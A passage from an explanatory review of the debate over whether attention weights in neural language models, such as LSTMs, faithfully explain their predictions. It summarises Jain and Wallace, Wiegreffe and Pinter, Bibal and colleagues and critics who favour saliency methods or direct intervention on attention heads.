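Grimsley and colleagues recommend that researchers look for non-causal explanations, such as mathematical ones. One such explanation is the count of free dimensions, which shows why other weights can give the same output. But it can't help someone who wants a decision changed, and Grimsley and colleagues worry that such people will waste effort on factors that make no difference. Changing the input words and rerunning the model addresses that worry more directly.

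### What the two sides accept

Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that adversarial distributions exist for LSTM models in some classification tasks. They write that this should make researchers who expect attention to provide "one true, faithful interpretation" of how a model links its inputs to its outputs hesitate. They do not think the results count against using heat maps only as plausible reasons for a prediction.

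Jain and Wallace limit their firmest conclusions to recurrent encoders. They finally say the adversarial weights show that one can't conclude a model made a prediction because it attended to the input in a particular way. This claim is narrower than their title and compatible with Wiegreffe and Pinter's findings.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to do by default. Jain and Wallace advise against presenting highlighted words as responsible for an output. In their 2020 summary, Wiegreffe and Pinter warn against a single verdict for all models and encourage researchers to test each task and setting. The large difference between film reviews and positive diabetes cases supports such testing. Until someone has run the tests, though, Jain and Wallace's advice is safer, because a heat map looks the same whether or not the prediction depended on the weights it shows.

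Bibal and colleagues consider it an open question how to evaluate faithfulness. They reviewed the papers that build on both sides of the debate and found that these often based their claims on only one or two tasks, with different architectures, which makes their results hard to compare. Researchers also tend to judge attention by its agreement with gradients or LIME, methods that can themselves mislead. Chaszczewicz similarly concluded in 2023 that the evaluations conflict too much to guarantee anything about a new task.

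Some critics doubt that the question is worth settling. *The elephant in the interpretability room* asks why anyone should use attention when saliency methods, which estimate the importance of inputs directly, already exist. It reports that saliency methods align words better than attention does even in translation, where heat maps began. Bibal and colleagues answer that networks learn attention weights anyway, so it would be convenient if the weights could also serve as explanations. It would be less convenient if every heat map first needed a separate test.

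Kadem and Zheng take the adversarial results as a reason to stop relying on heat maps and intervene on attention heads directly. They read the results as showing that several attention patterns can implement the same computation. The per-input search establishes only that different weights on the same hidden states can give the same output. But their recommendation doesn't depend on the broader claim, because removing or altering a head measures its effect on the output, whatever its weights seem to highlight.
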